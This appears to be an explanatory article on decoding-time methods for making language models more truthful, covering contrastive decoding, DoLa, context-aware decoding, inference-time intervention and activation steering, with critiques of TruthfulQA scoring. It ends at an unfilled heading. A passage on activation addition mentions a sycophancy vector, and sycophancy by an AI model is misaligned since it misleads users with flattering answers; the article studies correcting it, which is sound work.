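# Why decoding methods for truthfulness are brittle: prompt sensitivity, limited generalisation and dependence on internal model states

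## What are truthfulness decoding methods, and what are they accused of?

Truthfulness decoding methods are techniques for making a language model's answers more truthful without changing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. They act while the model is writing. Some change how it picks each word, and others shift the numbers it computes before that. The two best-known methods were published in 2023 with large reported gains, which later work has called brittle. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) criticise the older methods for being sensitive to the prompt, generalising poorly and depending on the model's internal states.

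Nearly all the evidence on either side comes from open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which anyone can download and inspect. Most of these are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, and it is unclear how much of what follows would hold for those.

### How a model produces a token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, the smallest model in the family used in much of the early work, has 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a network that processes each vector separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the vectors change gradually from layer to layer. All these vectors, in the layers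 and in the heads, make up the model's internal state. Papers also call them hidden states or activations.

After the last layer, a component called the vocabulary head converts the newest vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token the model could write next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_x is the logit of token x, the token's probability is exp(z_x) divided by the sum of exp(z_y) over all tokens y. If only three tokens existed, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

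Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding, the usual baseline, adds the most probable token to the text and repeats the process. Sampling instead picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so under greedy decoding a method changes the output only if it gives a different token the highest logit. Changing one token early in an answer can change all the text after it.

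### The premise, and two ways of acting on it

The case for interfering at this stage starts from a distinction in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) between two reasons why a model gives a false answer. The model may have failed to learn something. When asked for 1241 × 123, the 2020 model GPT-3 gave 14812, but the product is 152,643. Or the model may have learned human writing too well. The paper calls the resulting error an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is probable because people often write it. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces, while the largest version said you would have seven years of bad luck.

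The larger model presumably still contained the fact that mirrors break. Decoding methods assume that a model may hold the right answer and still give a wrong one, so changing how it generates text could bring out the right one. They cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The assumption is also hard to check. Lin and colleagues noted in a footnote that interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models, offered no systematic way to decide whether a model really "knows" an answer.

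Two families of methods are based on this premise. Contrastive methods score each candidate token by the difference between two next-token distributions, so a token scores highly if the more trusted distribution gives it a much higher probability than the less trusted one does. The main example is DoLa (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which takes the more trusted distribution from a late layer of the model and the less trusted one from an early layer.

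Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it generates text. The vector points in a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The best-known form, inference-time intervention (ITI), finds such directions using answers labelled true or false and applies them at selected attention heads.

These methods are attractive mainly because they need little data and computing. Fine-tuning a model for factual accuracy takes large annotated datasets and a lot of computing, whereas ITI needs a few hundred labelled examples. DoLa needs no fine-tuning, second model or external database, and Chuang and colleagues found that it increased decoding time by only 1% to 8%. The reported gains were large given how little the methods require. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) cites gains of 12 to 17 percentage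 points for DoLa on LLaMA models, and a rise in truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% for ITI on Alpaca, a LLaMA model with light instruction training.

### What the scores measure

Those numbers come from TruthfulQA, the benchmark that most of this literature relies on. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies, all written to draw out common misconceptions. Lin and colleagues tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. The best model of 2021 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a human participant answered 94% truthfully.

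An answer counts as truthful here if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that answered every question with "No comment" would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were "informative", meaning that they reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. The best model's answers were both truthful and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the human, a much wider gap than on truthfulness alone. In an example from Chuang and colleagues, LLaMA-33B was asked about the effects of red shoes and had no comment, which was scored as truthful but not informative. With DoLa, it replied that red shoes make it more difficult to hide, which was scored as informative but not truthful.

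Human marking is expensive, so most papers use a language model, called a judge, to assign the marks. The original judge, a fine-tuned GPT-3, matched human verdicts on truth in 90% to 96% of cases. Later papers use other judges, and their scores are not on the same scale.

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice form, in which the model writes nothing. The researcher takes ready-made true and false answers and computes how probable the model finds each one, given the question. Three scores are in use:

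- MC1 is the share of questions on which the answer designated as best gets a higher probability than every false answer.
- MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to the true answers, averaged over questions.
- MC3, as *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) defines it, is the average share of true answers that get a higher probability than the false ones.

The three scores can differ a lot on one question. Suppose a model gives the best answer a probability of 0.05 and two other true answers 0.01 each, while two false answers get 0.02 and 0.01. MC1 is 100%, MC2 is 70% (0.07 out of 0.10) and MC3 is 33%, because only one of the three true answers is more probable than both false ones. In practice, DoLa raised MC2 on LLaMA-33B from 49.5% to 62.3%, while MC1 fell from 31.7% to 30.5%. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to MC1 being a winner-takes-all score that fluctuates more.

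There are doubts about the answer sets too. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice questions without seeing the question, largely by picking the odd answer out. The benchmark's own team responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. *New, Improved Multiple-Choice TruthfulQA* (2025) recommends this version from now on, but reports that models scored much the same on both and concludes that older results are probably valid. The odd-one-out trick should matter little for decoding papers anyway, because the usual procedure scores each answer separately and the model never sees the alternatives. Style is a more serious problem, because the audit *Judging by the Cover* found that a plain statistical classifier can tell true answers from false ones even in the new version, using only six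 surface cues such as word count, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. A decoding method that made a model more likely to produce cautious or negative sentences could therefore gain points without making it more truthful.

The open-ended scores have a different flaw, which is that papers use one label for two quantities. They usually combine the truthful and informative marks into a figure called "Truth\*Info" or "T\*I". Some multiply the two percentages, while others report the percentage of answers that earned both marks, which Sun calls %Both. The results agree only if the two marks are statistically independent, and they seldom are when some answers are refusals. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) gives both definitions in one sentence, as though they were the same.

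The table compares the printed scores with the product of the two percentages and with their smallest possible overlap (their sum minus 100). Contrastive decoding, in the third row, is an older method that contrasts a large model with a small one.

| Source and model | Truthful % | Informative % | Product | Smallest overlap | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues, LLaMA-7B, greedy | 30.4 | 96.3 | 29.3 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
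| Chuang and colleagues, LLaMA-33B, greedy | 62.5 | 69.0 | 43.1 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| Chuang and colleagues, LLaMA-33B, contrastive decoding | 81.5 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 26.5 | 36.7 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, greedy | 58.8 | 89.0 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 52.3 |
| Sun, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, greedy | 66.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 59.0 |

In both greedy LLaMA rows, the printed score is within 0.2 points of the minimum possible overlap between truthful and informative answers. This is expected if the column counts answers with both marks and nearly every uninformative answer was a refusal, which is truthful by definition. But the contrastive decoding row equals the product of the two rates, as do that method's rows for two other model sizes, so the column seems to mix two measures. DoLa's lead over greedy decoding still holds, because DoLa's rows also fit the count of answers with both marks. Contrastive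 decoding probably looks better than it should, since its true overlap on LLaMA-33B could be as low as 26.5%. In Sun's data the product is instead too low, at 45.5%, when 59.0% of answers earned both marks. Neither measure can be converted into the other without the marks for each answer, so a gain of two or three points in one paper cannot be compared with a similar gain in another.

Four other benchmarks recur:

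- FACTOR gives a model a long passage with four possible continuations, one of them correct, and records whether it finds the correct one the most probable.
- HaluEval collects tasks in question answering, dialogue and summarisation that tend to provoke invented content. TurnTrout advises against using it, because answer length alone often gives the invented answers away.
- TriviaQA tests recall of general knowledge. In *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) a response counts as correct if any part of it exactly matches an accepted answer.
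- WikiQA consists of questions that Wikipedia can answer, 633 of them in its test set.

### The three charges

Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that existing decoding strategies often suffer from "prompt sensitivity, limited generalization, or dependence on internal model states". They were introducing a competing method, which adjusts logits using a few annotated examples, so they had a reason to stress the faults of the older ones. In the body of the paper, they make different objections to different methods. Prompt sensitivity is mainly their objection to in-context learning, which puts worked examples into the prompt and is not a decoding method. Their closest objection to a decoding method is that context-aware decoding, which contrasts a model's predictions with and without a supporting text, is sensitive to the quality of that text. They criticise DoLa for relying on the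 layer structure of particular models. We therefore can't assume that every method has all three faults, and we need to define each fault in a way that an experiment can test.

A method is prompt-sensitive if its effect changes when the wording or surrounding context changes but the question does not. The effect for a given wording p is the method's score under p minus greedy decoding's score under p. If a new prompt lowers both scores by ten points, the method's effect is unchanged. The subtraction is needed because the prompt also affects unmodified models. Lin and colleagues found that different prompts changed GPT-3's truthfulness considerably, but not the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference to the models' truthfulness scores.

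Limited generalisation means that the effect shrinks or disappears when something larger changes, such as the task, the dataset, the model (for instance, from LLaMA to another family) or the kind of training. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people now use, has been trained further to follow instructions. Sun points out that the large early gains came from base or lightly tuned models. For a test to be fair, researchers should also disclose whether they searched for new settings after the change. If a method works on a new model only after a new search, then only the general procedure has transferred, and the user needs labelled data to find the new settings.

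Dependence on internal states covers three separate problems. First, if a company sells a model through an interface that returns only text, its customers have no layers to contrast and no activations to shift. Second, layers and heads differ from model to model, so someone has to choose among them. Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"* supports only the first generation of LLaMA and lists the candidate early layers by hand for each model size and task. On TruthfulQA these are layers 16 to 30 for the 7B model and 60 to 78 for the 65B model; on FACTOR the 7B model uses layers 0 to 14. Money or engineering might solve these first two problems. Third, the internal states may contain only something that tends to accompany the truth in one dataset, such as a style of answering, rather than the truth itself. One can test this by checking whether a direction that separates true from false statements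 in one dataset also separates them in another.

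## How do contrastive methods choose a different word?

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced the contrastive score that most later methods use. They wanted to generate long passages that stay on topic without repeating themselves, rather than to improve truthfulness. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so they ran a large model (the expert) and a small one (the amateur) on the same text and favoured tokens to which the expert assigned a much higher probability than the amateur did.

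### The score and the cut-off

Let p(x) be the probability of token x in the more trusted prediction and q(x) its probability in the less trusted one. The score of x is then:

- log p(x) − log q(x), if p(x) is at least α times the probability of the top token under p;
- −∞ otherwise, which removes the token.

The score, log p − log q, equals log(p/q), so it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A token that is six times as probable under p as under q scores log 6, or about 1.8, whether the probabilities are 60% and 10% or 0.06% and 0.01%. The method therefore needs a cut-off to exclude improbable tokens. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, which removes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability.

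The cut-off prevents two errors. The first is choosing a nonsensical token. In one example from Li and colleagues, the expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, and the amateur gave it about eight in a hundred trillion. The ratio is close to 40,000, higher than for any sensible continuation, so without a cut-off "NetMessage" would have been chosen. The second error is rejecting an obvious token. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its score was almost zero, lower than that of bad continuations. No other token comes near a tenth of that probability, so the cut-off leaves "orn" as the only candidate. When Li and colleagues removed the cut-off on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

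The same rule limits what a contrast can correct. If the top token has more than about 91% of the probability, all the other tokens together have less than a tenth of its probability, so none of them can pass and the method chooses the same token as greedy decoding. It therefore can't correct a falsehood that the model produces with such high confidence. When the model is less sure, the method can choose a token with barely a tenth of the top token's probability.

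### What each method subtracts

The main methods differ in where the less trusted prediction comes from. In the table, z is a logit, and λ, ε and β are intervention strengths that the user chooses.

| Method | More trusted prediction | Less trusted prediction | Score of a token | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Large model | Small model | log p(large) − log p(small) | A second model with the same vocabulary |
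| DoLa | Final layer | Early layer | log p(final) − log p(early) | Readable layers, and data for choosing among them |
| Context-aware decoding | Prompt with a document | Prompt without it | (1 + λ) z(with) − λ z(without) | A relevant and accurate document |
| Instructive decoding | Normal instruction | Noisy instruction | z(normal) − ε z(noisy) | A well-chosen bad instruction |
| Induce-then-contrast decoding | Original model | Copy induced to hallucinate | β log p(original) − log p(copy) | False training examples or a misleading prompt |

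Some formulas use logits and others use log-probabilities, but this choice does not affect the ranking of tokens, because within one prediction the two differ by the same amount for every token.

Contrastive decoding and DoLa subtract the second prediction at full weight. Context-aware decoding usually subtracts it at a third or half the weight of the first, and instructive decoding at 0.3. The last two methods keep part of the original log-probability in the score, which helps explain why their formulas have no cut-off. At half weight, "NetMessage" would still score far below an ordinary word because its own probability is tiny.

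Li and colleagues' experiments also show that subtracting a second prediction helps when it exaggerates the first one's faults, and can do harm when it is mostly right. They used the smallest model in the expert's family as the amateur, for instance OPT-125M against OPT-13B, and found that text improved as the gap in size grew. But when they used a trigram model, which looks only at the two preceding words, MAUVE dropped to 0.73 because the trigram model's mistakes were too crude to resemble the expert's. In summarisation, subtracting a small model's prediction gave worse results than subtracting nothing, which they attributed to the small model's most likely summaries already being good.

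Context-aware decoding is meant for prompts that include a document. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a text stating that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two", in line with its older training data. Their method raises the tokens that the document makes more probable. They set λ to 0.5 for summarisation and to 1 for tasks where the document contradicts what the model learned in training. (They call this strength α, the letter that Li and colleagues use for the cut-off.)

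Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on the NQ-Swap dataset from 9.6% to 37.7%. This large gain is not a gain in truthfulness, because each NQ-Swap document has a random name in place of the correct answer, so the answers scored as correct are false. The method makes a model agree with its document, whether or not the document is true. On TruthfulQA, where questions come without a document, Nguyen and colleagues measured lower scores with context-aware decoding than with greedy decoding.

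*Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) keeps the question but damages the instruction, then subtracts the resulting predictions from the model's usual ones. Kim and colleagues tried deleting and shuffling the instruction's words, leaving it out, replacing it with a random word, and telling the model to do the opposite. The more an instruction damaged the answers when used alone, the more it tended to help when subtracted, and the "opposite" instruction usually helped most. The gains were modest for models trained on similar tasks. Across 119 new tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model went from 45.4 to 46.7 on Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Alpaca-7B, which had not had that training, went from 23.6 to 31.4. When the subtracted version had no instruction, results were stable for ε between 0.1 and 0.4 and got worse above that. Kim and colleagues set out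 to test how well models follow instructions, not whether their answers are true.

Induce-then-contrast decoding is designed to make a model's answers more truthful. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, fine-tuned a copy of the model on false statements and subtracted the copy's predictions from the original's, with the same kind of cut-off as Li and colleagues. They tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model, using a copy trained on 10,000 false question-and-answer pairs from HaluEval. On TruthfulQA, MC1 rose from 37.6% to 46.3% and MC2 from 54.6% to 69.1%. When they reversed the subtraction, the model wrote a fluent and wholly invented biography of the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov, in which he graduated from university in 2031.

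The results depended on how they made the bad copy:

- A system prompt asking for fabricated information, with no fine-tuning, left MC1 almost unchanged at 37.9%.
- With 1,000 false examples instead of 10,000, MC2 reached only 57.6%.
- With false summaries instead of false answers, it reached 63.7%.

For writing biographies, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy on 3,500 false biographies. The gain was much smaller there. The score for factual precision, based on checking each claim, rose from 63.8 to 66.3. The difference may arise because a copy trained on false answers also learns their style, and subtracting that style could raise multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA without correcting any factual errors. The experiments do not separate the effect of removing style from that of correcting errors. The method also takes about 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding, and Zhang and colleagues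 note that it does not yet work with proprietary models that hide their output probabilities.

Newer methods look for easier ways to produce the bad prediction. *HICD* (2025) disperses the model's attention so that it hallucinates more, and *DHI* (2026) changes the training objective so that it needs only ordinary factual data. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes DeCoRe, which masks retrieval heads, the attention heads that fetch information from earlier text. There is some reason for caution about all contrastive methods, because *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that, in models that take images as well as text, the benchmark gains came from changed decoding behaviour and the models did not invent fewer objects.

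### DoLa step by step

DoLa gets both predictions from one run of one model. It applies the vocabulary head to the vectors from earlier layers as well as the last, which gives a next-token distribution for each layer. This works without extra training because the vectors change gradually from layer to layer, so a vector from a middle layer is already in roughly the form the vocabulary head needs.

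The next step is to choose which early layer to subtract. For each candidate layer j, DoLa measures how far its distribution q_j is from the final layer's distribution p, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If m is the average of the two distributions, the divergence is

½ Σ p(x) log(p(x) / m(x)) + ½ Σ q_j(x) log(q_j(x) / m(x)),

with both sums running over all tokens. It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when no token has a positive probability in both. The candidate with the largest divergence becomes the premature layer, and DoLa repeats the choice for every token it writes. The score is then log p(x) − log q(x), where q is the premature layer's distribution, with Li and colleagues' cut-off at α = 0.1.

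For DoLa, Chuang and colleagues chose the layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, because a big change after that layer suggests that the later layers have added something, which they hoped would often be factual knowledge. Chuang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), gives an example in which LLaMA-7B answers a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. At layer 24 of 32, the divergence from the final layer was 21.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the last digit of "1986", but only 0.06 × 10⁻⁵ for "Nobel", which the model could copy from the question. The prediction of the year was therefore still changing in the last few layers, well after the prediction of "Nobel" had settled.

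A larger check on 3,250 news sentences found a weaker version of the same pattern. For 76% of the tokens outside names, the layer most different from the final one was layer 0, the raw word vectors before any processing. For tokens in names, the figure was only 36%, and more than half of all name tokens had their most different layer in the upper part of the model. This supports the idea that predictions of names form in the later layers, but it doesn't show that predictions formed there are true.

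Suppose that the question is which city is the capital of Washington State, and that the probabilities are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Final layer | Premature layer | Ratio | Probability after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Olympia | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Tacoma | 0.04 | not needed | not needed | 0 |

The remaining probability is spread thinly over other tokens. Greedy decoding picks Seattle, which is wrong. DoLa first applies a cut-off of 0.05, a tenth of Seattle's probability of 0.50, which removes Tacoma and every other token except Seattle and Olympia. Seattle then scores log 1 = 0 and Olympia scores log 6 ≈ 1.79. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 1/7 for Seattle and 6/7 (about 0.86) for Olympia, making Olympia the most likely token.

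Without the cut-off, Tacoma would have beaten Olympia if the premature layer had given Tacoma a probability of 0.001, because its ratio would have been 40. If Seattle, rather than Olympia, had gained probability in the later layers, DoLa would have promoted Seattle. The calculation favours tokens that gain probability late and uses no other information about which answer is correct.

### Choosing the layers

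DoLa searches only one block of layers, called a bucket. Chuang and colleagues divided the layers into two to four buckets, with two for LLaMA-7B and four for LLaMA-65B, and considered only even-numbered layers. They chose the bucket for each task using validation data. For TruthfulQA, they split the questions in half, chose the bucket with the best MC3 score on one half, and tested it on the other. DoLa needs no training, but choosing the bucket requires labelled answers.

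The highest bucket worked best on TruthfulQA for all four model sizes, and the lowest worked best on FACTOR and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Chuang and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA's short answers depend on a few factual words, which the model determines in its later layers, whereas the long sentences in FACTOR contain many ordinary words that are better contrasted with a lower layer. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and it gives a user with a new task only a rough idea of which bucket to try.

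They also tested a simpler version that always subtracts the same layer, and warned that the best layer depends on the data. On two random samples of GSM8K problems, layer 10 was best for one and layer 2 for the other. On TruthfulQA, they selected layer 36 for the 65B model using one half of the questions and layer 72 using the other. The fixed layer did better on LLaMA-7B, where they selected layer 30 with either half. Subtracting it gave an MC2 of 68.3%, compared with 63.8% for the version that chooses a layer for each token. The argument for choosing dynamically is that it takes only two to four validation runs, instead of 16 to 40, and depends less on having validation data from the same source. Choosing layers at random did worse than greedy decoding on FACTOR for three of the four model sizes, so the divergence measure seems to help.

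### The original results

Chuang and colleagues ran their main tests on the first-generation LLaMA models from 2023. Each cell shows the percentage score with greedy decoding, then with DoLa.

| Model | TruthfulQA MC2 | TruthfulQA T\*I | FACTOR (Wikipedia) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
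| LLaMA-33B | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The gains are large on TruthfulQA but a few points at most elsewhere, and on the Wikipedia passages they almost disappear for the two larger models. Later tests on newer models found much smaller gains, even on TruthfulQA. Nguyen and colleagues measured changes in T\*I of between zero and one point on two Qwen2.5 models and a Mistral model.

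About half of the MC2 gain on LLaMA-7B comes from a scoring choice. DoLa normally ends by applying softmax, as in the Seattle example. Chuang and colleagues left this step out only for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, because the scores were higher without it. With softmax, MC2 was 52.2%, a gain of 11.6 points over greedy decoding instead of 23.2. MC1 barely changed, and the choice has no effect on answers written with greedy decoding.

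Refusals complicate the T\*I results. Chuang and colleagues also tested contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur. On LLaMA-33B, truthful answers rose by 19 points but informative ones fell by 24, because the model replied "I have no comment", which the prompt lists as a possible reply, to 62.7% of the questions, up from 38.1%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the 33B model follows the prompt better than the 7B model does, so subtracting the smaller model makes the refusal even more probable. If so, the subtraction amplified a difference between the two models, as designed, but that difference was in following instructions and had little to do with knowledge.

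DoLa had the opposite effect on the same model. Refusals fell from 38.1% to 8.2%, and the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. T\*I still rose by 17 points, because many more answers were informative. Dividing T\*I by the share of informative answers gives a rough estimate of how often an informative answer was true. This estimate rose from 46% with greedy decoding to 53% with DoLa, a much smaller gain than the one in T\*I. LLaMA-7B provides better evidence for DoLa, because it rarely refused even without DoLa, and its estimate rose from 28% to 42%.

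## How does activation steering push a model toward true answers?

Contrastive methods change only the final scores, whereas activation steering changes the internal state from which the model computes them. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced ITI, the version that most later papers use as a baseline. (They are not the Li and colleagues who introduced contrastive decoding.)

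*Inference-Time Intervention*, by Li, Patel and colleagues, starts from a gap between probe accuracy and generation accuracy in LLaMA-7B. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, in this case truth, from a model's internal state. The best probe told true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were much less reliable. The paper reports a gap of about 40 points, but the post announcing it gives figures of 83% and 30%, a gap of more than 50 points.

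Neither figure measures how much the model knows but fails to write. A probe only has to label an answer that someone else wrote, while the model has to write a true answer itself. TruthfulQA has on average 4.1 false answers for every 3.2 true ones, so a probe that labelled everything false would be right about 56% of the time, a baseline that doesn't apply to the model's written answers.

### ITI step by step

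Each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, which makes 1,024 in all, and each head outputs a vector of 128 numbers. ITI looks for the heads whose outputs best separate true answers from false ones. The preparation has five steps:

1. Pair every TruthfulQA question with each of its ready-made answers and label the pairs true or false. This gave Li, Patel and colleagues 5,918 pairs.
2. Run the model on each pair and save every head's output at the last token, when the model has processed the whole answer.
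3. Train one linear probe per head. It multiplies each of the head's 128 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is true.
4. Test the probes on pairs kept out of training, rank the heads by accuracy and keep the top K. The best was head 18 in layer 14, with the 83.3% mentioned above.
5. For each of these heads, compute a truth direction and the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.

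When the model then answers a question, ITI shifts the chosen heads at every token it generates. Leaving out the layer's other network, the calculation in layer l is

x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_h (a_h + α σ_h θ_h),

where the sum runs over the layer's heads. The vector x_l enters the layer and a_h is the output of head h. The matrix Q_h converts the head's 128 numbers into the 4,096 that the layers pass on. The truth direction θ_h has length 1, σ_h is the standard deviation from step 5, and α is the intervention strength. For heads outside the top K, θ_h is zero.

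The added term, α σ_h θ_h, does not depend on the question or the text so far. One can therefore compute it once and store it, so ITI takes very little compute to run. Because the term is fixed, the model gets the same push whether it was about to write something true or false.

In one of their main tests, Li, Patel and colleagues steered 48 heads, only about 5% of the total, with an α of 15, which shifts each head's output by 15 standard deviations. If a head's outputs for true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe accuracy of 83% implies that the two averages are at most about two standard deviations apart. The shift is therefore at least seven times that gap, and it takes the heads' outputs well outside their normal range.

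### Two ways to choose the direction

One candidate for θ is the probe's own set of weights, since the probe has learned to separate true from false. The other is the difference between the average output for true answers and the average for false ones, which Li, Patel and colleagues call the mass mean shift. They compared the two on LLaMA-7B, using the truthful-and-informative score:

| Direction | Score (%) |
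|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5 |
| Random direction | 31.2 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 |
| Difference between means | 42.3 |

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a reason why the direction from the trained classifier does worse than the difference between means. Suppose, for example, that an internal state consists of two numbers. A true statement raises the first number by 1, while the statement's topic raises both numbers by the same amount, which varies from topic to topic. A probe with weights (1, −1) classifies perfectly, because subtracting the second number from the first cancels out the topic. But adding (1, −1) to the state also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with truth. If the true and false statements cover the same topics, the topics average out and the difference between means is (1, 0), exactly the change that truth makes. If they don't,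 the difference between means also includes a difference in topic.

Marks and Tegmark tested both directions on Llama 2 models. They learned the directions from statements about which country a city is in, then shifted the internal state while the model labelled translations of Spanish words as true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it labels a true one. With the 13B model, the probe direction scored 0.13 and the difference between means scored 0.77. With the 70B model, the scores were almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.58, and the probe direction was better at making true statements look false (0.99 against 0.89).

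Other work confirms that the direction that classifies best need not be the best one to add. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested directions for steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conflicting instructions. The direction that separated the cases best was a difference between means, adjusted to cancel out interfering features such as the topic in the example above, which makes it similar to a probe's weights. Steering with it reached a success rate of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, while the average of four separate probe directions reached 0.530. How much the choice matters probably depends on the model. For honesty, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured an average cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction of 0.94 on a Llama model and 0.80 on a Qwen model, where 1 means identical directions.

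### The original results

Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% is in the combined score for truthful and informative answers, although the paper's abstract and Sun both describe it as a gain in truthfulness. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes the combined score as the product of the two rates. If so, dividing it by the truthful rate gives the informative rate, which is how the last column was calculated. Vicuna is another instruction-tuned LLaMA model. Each cell shows the percentage without ITI, then with it.

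| Model | Combined score | Truthful | Informative (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 97 → 89 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 |

Alpaca became twice as truthful and hardly less informative, while Vicuna and the base model lost more informativeness as they became more truthful. Li, Patel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. As the steering strength α grows, more answers are truthful but fewer are informative, so the combined score rises at first and then falls. The user has to find the best α with labelled questions, and it may differ for another model or task. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) therefore fixes each steering method's strength before stress-testing it.

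For LLaMA-7B, ITI and two simpler methods each used the same small part of TruthfulQA, 5% or about 300 question-and-answer pairs. ITI reached a combined score of 43.5%, higher than fine-tuning (36.1%) but lower than putting worked examples into the prompt (49.5%). Adding ITI to that prompt raised the score only slightly, to 51.4%.

Multiple-choice accuracy improved much less than written answers did. It rose from 27.8% to 31.9% on Alpaca, and from 25.7% to 25.9% on LLaMA-7B in the test with 5% of the data. Wang and Veitch point out that the two kinds of score can diverge, because a model may assign a higher probability to a ready-made true answer than to a false one and still be unlikely to write either.

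### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, CAA, which later tests often compare with ITI. It uses pairs of prompts that contain the same two-option question and differ only in the last letter, A or B. One letter stands for the target behaviour and the other for its opposite. If a(q, c) is the vector at a given layer when the model processes letter c after question q, the steering vector is the average of a(q, behaviour) − a(q, opposite) over all pairs. While the model writes, CAA multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds it at that layer, at every token after the prompt. Like ITI, CAA uses a difference between means, but it doesn't use probes or require choosing heads. The user still has to choose a layer, and Panickssery and colleagues tried them all before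 choosing layer 13 for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

To make a hallucination vector, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions, each with an accurate and an invented answer. On 50 further questions, subtracting the vector lowered the average probability that Llama-2-13B-Chat gave to the invented answer from 0.54 to 0.42, and adding it raised the probability to 0.78. On a two-option version of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, subtracting the vector also reduced the probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.57. Guessing would give 0.50, so the model lost almost half of its lead over guessing. This gives some reason to doubt their conclusion that CAA does little damage to general ability. They did not test the hallucination vector on TruthfulQA, but subtracting a sycophancy vector (sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear) raised the 13B model's score there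 from 0.60 to 0.62. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) compared CAA and ITI directly and found CAA better on multiple-choice tests.

### What has to be true for steering to work

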